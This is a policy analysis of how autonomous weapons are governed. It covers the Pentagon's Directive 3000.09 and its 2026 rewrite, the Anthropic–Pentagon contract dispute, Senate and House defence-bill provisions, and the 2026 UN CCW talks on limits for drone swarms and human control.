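Choosing a specific target group might satisfy the Pentagon's rule on human judgment over force. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Operators selected the targets on their screens, while software could adjust a drone's path after the drone lost its link and help it prioritise targets. Parked aircraft at a particular airfield are a discrete group, and they don't usually scatter in the few minutes before a strike.

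An article in Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a specific tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. That should probably depend on whether anyone kept track of the tanks. If another drone followed each tank from above, the targets are still the ones the operator chose. If the software has to guess which tanks in the area belonged to the formation, it is selecting targets, and the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive does not say this explicitly, and a manufacturer that wanted to avoid a review could argue the opposite.

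The US military has used automated defences for decades, such as the Phalanx gun that protects ships from missiles. A similar system at a staffed base needs no senior review if it fires only at incoming drones, but would need one if it also fired at intruders on foot. This exemption from review does not clearly cover a system defending an unstaffed ammunition depot.

Supervision is the weakest point because an operator must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", yet the exemption exists for attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle. If the system began firing at an airliner, the operator could stop the whole system, but probably not in time to save that plane.

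### How often officials have held a review

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Pentagon has been much less open since the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes an official who said the process had begun but the details were "not unclassified". Other officials refused to discuss any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still called the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

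The absence of reviews up to 2019 is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody proposed a weapon that needed review by the three senior officials. Perhaps programme managers kept a person in the firing decision to avoid a review, in which case the directive restrained them even though no review took place. They may also have classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. The 2023 version requires managers to document why a weapon is exempt, which should make such a classification harder to justify, but outsiders can't read the documents.

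Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive lethal autonomous weapon, and no statement from the Pentagon that it hadn't. Some members of Congress should know more, because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026, a contract dispute arose over who may limit autonomous weapons. On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth required companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or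 for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months for the change. Anthropic sued on 9 March. In preliminary rulings, a federal district court blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused the company's request to suspend them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that refusal undid the earlier order.

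Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, not principle. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

Anthropic had reportedly asked how the military was using Claude, and Pentagon officials worried that the company might disapprove of some operations and try to restrict the model. A military that depends on software has good reason not to want a private company to be able to withdraw it. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, to protect it from the decisions of chief executives.

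A company might be a poor judge of military operations and still be right that its product isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill. In theory the directive already deals with reliability, because an untested weapon should fail the senior review. But the directive is policy, not law, so "any lawful use" limits the Pentagon much less than the directive does. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive or waived the review, a supplier that had accepted Hegseth's terms would have no contractual grounds to object.

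Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision alone does not show this, because the directive remained in force and the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. The concern became more plausible in June, when the president ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

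### The rewrite due in September

The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated directive and required annual reviews after that.

The memorandum contains little about what the update should change. Its general aim is to speed up the military's use of AI, partly by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor them and take corrective action. A drone with no radio link could hardly meet that standard after launch. The memorandum does not require the update to keep or remove the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

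The memorandum also turned the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into policy. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

The new directive was due on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a version without announcing it. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the defence committees, but not the public, within 30 days. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due within 90 days, and part of the policy may stay secret. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the American rules.

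### The Senate's attempt to write the rule into law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that would turn the directive into law, making it harder to change. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

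According to Liang, the draft would require the following of the systems it covers:

- **Supervision:** human operators must be able to supervise the system and receive enough data to monitor it.
- **Termination:** people must have a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
- **Records:** the system must keep the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
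- **An incident repository:** the Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

It would also write the senior review into law and forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The supervision and termination requirements in the Senate's draft could be stricter than the directive. At present, a commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon that then searches for targets out of contact. That weapon would be illegal if the draft requires a working link throughout the flight, but it might remain legal if a timer that ends the attack counts as a means of termination. The difference matters most under jamming, when a commander has the strongest reason to want a weapon that works without a link.

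Keeping records of target selection would help investigators after a mistake, and might let the United States show a foreign government that an attack was an error. But an expendable drone's records are likely to be destroyed when it hits the target, unless it transmits them first. The requirement could therefore be much more expensive for a one-way weapon than for a wingman drone that returns to base.

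The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. It would have required the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues.

The House committee released the final compromise bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. It is uncertain whether the Senate committee's broader rules survived. The committee's June vote is weak evidence that they did, because the two chambers negotiate the final text and the House had preferred to leave the details to the Pentagon.

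### What could go wrong with a quick rewrite

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that under weaker safeguards, weapons could kill American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in countries that host American forces. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an incident by fooling a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

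This is a plausible strategy for a weaker opponent. Both sides in Ukraine already use decoys to fool recognition software. An enemy that tricked an American drone into attacking a village near an allied air base might keep more aircraft out of the war than it could with missiles. American wingmen would be particularly vulnerable to this in the Pacific, because they need runways within several hundred miles of the fighting.

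Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied the danger, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. He also told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. That resembles the moral hazard argument about drones, though the surveys supporting that argument were about uncrewed aircraft, not weapons that work without an operator.

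Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that the current directive was drafted to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to put reliability first. Soldiers have a strong reason to reject a drone that might attack friendly troops. But that reason is weaker when the people at risk are civilians in another country, or when a commander is losing a battle and has only an unreliable weapon available.

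Neither a careful rewrite of the directive nor careful application of it would satisfy people who want a person to approve every attack. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the directive exists so that the Pentagon can develop and field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needs them. Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force.

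Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, emphasises the opposite danger, that any policy could be out of date within six months. This is a good reason to avoid rules about particular technologies, but less of a reason to rewrite the definitions in a hurry. The definition of an autonomous weapon, written in 2012, depends on who selects the target. It predates the use of neural networks in cheap attack drones, but it is still clear how it applies to the V2U.

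### Is the weapon the drone or the software behind it?

CSIS argues that officials applying the definition tend to focus too narrowly on the drone or missile, when the decision to attack may come from software elsewhere. Suppose a program combines reports from several sensors, identifies a lorry as a rocket launcher and sends its coordinates to a simple one-way drone. An official who examines only the drone sees a weapon that flies to the coordinates it is given. But if no person chose the lorry, the program and the drone together have selected and engaged a target.

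CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human action, including one that commands other weapons. The directive's definition arguably already covers such an agent together with the weapons it commands, because it depends on what a system does. But the directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and an explicit definition would prevent a manufacturer from using that exclusion by describing targeting software as a planning tool.

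In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks, although nobody has reported that it was inside an autonomous weapon. Early in the war American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. It is not publicly established that AI chose the school. Whether or not it did, a review of the missile would not have caught an error in the target list.

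Under CSIS's definition, too, a system could count as semi-autonomous if software proposes a target and a person clicks "approve", even if that person had two seconds and no other information, because the person has selected the target. A wider definition also needs a standard for what an operator must know before approving.

It could also be too wide. CSIS would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include software that plans routes or summarises intelligence. Three senior officials could not review all of it. A narrower test would be whether a change in the software's output can change who or what a weapon hits without a person noticing. Target lists would usually meet that test, but fuel schedules would not.

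### One approval for thousands of changing drones

The senior review suits an expensive missile that stays much the same for 20 years better than a cheap drone that may get new software every few weeks. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, but the directive does not define "substantially".

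Suppose five companies make small drones that choose their own targets, and each updates its software once a month. If one update in ten is a substantial change, six updates a year need a review, and each needs approval both before development and before fielding. Three of the Pentagon's busiest officials would then have to make 12 decisions a year for one type of drone. These numbers are invented, but the Pentagon had not held a single such review by March 2019. Officials would be tempted to call most changes minor or to issue waivers routinely.

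Most of the cheap drones the Pentagon is buying now probably avoid this problem, because a person picks their targets. The problem arises when commanders let the software choose because they have too few operators or face heavy jamming.

Officials who approve a type of weapon once also learn little about the harm it could do in large numbers, when even rare faults recur. The directive requires limits on time and area but not on how many autonomous weapons one person may launch or supervise, so a commander who releases 1,000 drones with one order may still comply with it.

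The current rule leaves room for a better method, because a weapon needs no new review while it stays within the scope of an earlier approval. Instead of approving a particular version of the software, officials could approve limits on the types of target, the surroundings, the time after launch and the number of drones per operator. Engineers could then change the code freely as long as the drones stayed within those limits and passed a fixed set of tests, including tests with decoys, civilian vehicles and lost links. Any change to the limits would go back to the senior officials.

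The directive already calls for automated tests of software changes where feasible, and for monitoring after a weapon enters service. Running those tests and reading the results is difficult with a testing office that has lost most of its posts. An incident repository like the Senate's would also help, because a fault that one unit sees once may look like bad luck until 50 units report it. The Pentagon would then need the power to ground every drone with the faulty software until engineers had fixed it.

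## The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone, but a rule that also binds Russia and China needs their agreement. Diplomats have discussed such a rule in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, cannot make the CCW's members negotiate, but in December 2025 it called for the draft to be completed "with a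 view to future negotiations".

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It contains "elements of an instrument", which are components for an agreement whose legal form the group left open. Governments discussed the report the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Austria wanted to use the elements to negotiate a protocol and said another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

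Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed opening negotiations at the CCW's conference in November. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, according to ABC News.

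Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Under the text on the screen at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

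The members therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. This is still progress, because the experts previously had only to formulate elements, and now governments have to produce a text. The choice of "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" probably matters less than the consensus requirement, which would let Russia or the United States block the result in 2028 in either case.

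### What the draft would forbid and what it would regulate

The fullest version of the elements is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the group later changed. Under this draft, an army that already obeys the laws of war would give up very little. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with those laws. It would also prohibit using any autonomous weapon against civilians, or when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

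The more specific provisions say what states "should" do, which is weaker:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during the flight;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

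The draft says "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. Neither this phrase nor the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires a person to approve each attack. But the draft, unlike the Pentagon's directive, would limit the number of attacks.

Most of these limits were already in the experts' 2023 report, which they also adopted by consensus and which said that states should limit targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The main dispute is over whether states *must* follow these limits.

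The September report kept a requirement for control and human judgement but lost other safeguards. In the last 15 hours of the talks, American and Russian diplomats removed wording that required "predictable and reliable" operation, according to anonymous sources in a press report relayed by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, which supports at least part of that account.

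### Which weapons count

The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, the chair explained that a weapon's intended purpose makes no difference to whether it meets the definition. By contrast, whether the Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous depends on what its owners intend.

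The definition has an exception for attacks in which people have chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets". An American wingman could therefore fall outside the definition on one flight and inside it on the next, without any change to the aircraft.

Delegates argued about how specific the choice of target must be, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway's example of a specific group was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not count as one, even if an operator had identified each of them. Norway also wanted people to have considered the circumstances of the attack. Israel opposed a proposed reference to the "moment of engagement", arguing that what matters is who chose the target, not exactly when the weapon strikes. China pointed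 out that operators of weapons triggered by their victims have never known when the attack would happen, so a strict rule on timing would cover many old weapons that are not autonomous. The same difficulty arises when tanks scatter before a swarm arrives, and the chair's explanation does not resolve it.

The definition also covers weapons and other technology "operating together", which could include a program that picks targets for a simple drone. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this wording might also include sensors that only sometimes contribute to an attack, so states might have to review those sensors as weapons.

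### The Red Cross limits on two kinds of drone

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that go further. In August 2026, its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people (Kampmark, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*). Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their use. It also wants states to use these weapons only where no civilians are present, and to ensure that people can supervise them and intervene in time.

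These limits affect different aircraft very differently. One case is a drone wingman with two missiles and a data link, under orders to attack any enemy fighter in a certain area. (If its operator chose each fighter, it would fall under the exception.) A contrasting case is a group of a hundred expendable drones that fly at 100 km/h for half an hour. Their software searches for tanks in a 4 km² area, and jamming cuts them off from their operators.

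| Proposed limit | Wingman with a link | Hundred drones under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects only, never people | Possible, if it can tell fighters from airliners | Possible for tanks, but rules out hunting infantry |
| Duration | The order can expire after a few minutes | The battery or fuel lasts 30 minutes |
| Area | Software keeps it inside | Software keeps them inside, if they can navigate |
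| Number of attacks | Two missiles | One attack per drone, so up to 100 |
| No civilians present | Easier in closed airspace | Difficult near towns and roads |
| Supervision and intervention | Possible while the link works | Impossible after launch |

Designers can meet the time limit for both systems, and the number of missiles or warheads sets a maximum number of attacks. But a hundred drones that cannot communicate with one another cannot keep to a lower total. Suppose the box contains ten tanks, ten drones destroy them, and the other 90 keep searching. If each of those then examines 20 civilian vehicles and mistakes one in a thousand for a tank (an invented rate), the swarm will attack about two civilian vehicles. A single drone with the same software would have a 2% chance of making that mistake. A commander could reduce the danger by launching 15 drones instead of a hundred, but would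 lose some of the advantage of mass.

The supervision requirement would ban the second system as its owner intends to use it, because nobody can stop a drone that receives no signals. Fibre-optic cables would restore control, but each drone would then need an operator. The December draft is more permissive because its "and/or" would allow a self-destruct timer instead of a person who can intervene. A ban on targeting people would also prevent such drones from attacking infantry, one of their most effective uses in Ukraine.

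A small attack of this kind may already have happened. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) reports that in 2024 ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. If that account is accurate, the attack was limited in area and number of drones but would have violated the proposed ban on targeting people.

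### Limits that an inspector cannot see

An inspector can count a wingman's missiles and measure its fuel tank, but whether the aircraft waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting. The limit on area is almost as hard to check. The hundred drones can fly 50 km in half an hour, so their batteries confine them only to a circle of about 7,850 km². That is nearly 2,000 times the size of the box they are supposed to search, and only their software keeps them inside the box.

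Giving inspectors the source code would help only a little, because the owner could install another version after they left. Governments are also unlikely to share it. Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey put on record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

Wreckage is more useful, but it can only show that human control was missing. The later V2U wrecks had no modem, which shows that nobody could have stopped those drones. Finding a modem would not show that anybody had approved the attack. A state could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its approved software with a neutral body, so that investigators could compare it with software from a wreck. They could detect an illegal version this way only if the drone's memory survived the explosion.

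A rule can still work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers doesn't provide for any, and armies have largely observed it. But they lost little by giving them up. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator would be valuable in any war with heavy jamming, so armies would be much more tempted to break a rule against it.

### The military objection and the reply

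The best military argument against a treaty is that an army that required human supervision of its drones would have to keep them on the ground, or let them return without attacking, whenever an enemy cut the link to their operators. The enemy could promise the same supervision but secretly change a setting so that its own drones attacked without it. Each side would then have good reason to suspect the other of cheating.

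Russia objected more broadly in September, telling the other governments that the laws of war already apply fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of a drone that reliably distinguishes a tank from a bus, but this is a reason to require such reliability.

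Austria replies that separate national interpretations risk undermining the law. Supporters of new rules also say that existing law imposes duties on states and people, not machines, which may leave gaps in accountability, ThePrint reports. If the hundred drones attack a bus, the commander can blame the software, the programmers can blame the commander's choice of area, and a court may find that neither intended the attack. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute argues that even the current proposals do not solve this problem.

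There is also some tension in the claim that existing law is sufficient. A treaty setting the proposed limits would further restrict a law-abiding army only if existing law does not already fully require them. Governments can reasonably answer that they fear how a court might later interpret a vague phrase. Turkey stated that "control and human judgment" must not mean constant direct control over a weapon.

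Armies have a strong objection to a rule that a person must always be able to intervene, because jamming can make intervention impossible. They have a much weaker case against binding limits on time, area, targets and the number of drones in one attack, since weapons that follow those limits could still work under jamming. Such limits seem the most likely basis for a compromise, even though outsiders could check only some of them.

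Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could have strict, legally binding rules, but it would probably not bind the countries that build the most of these weapons.
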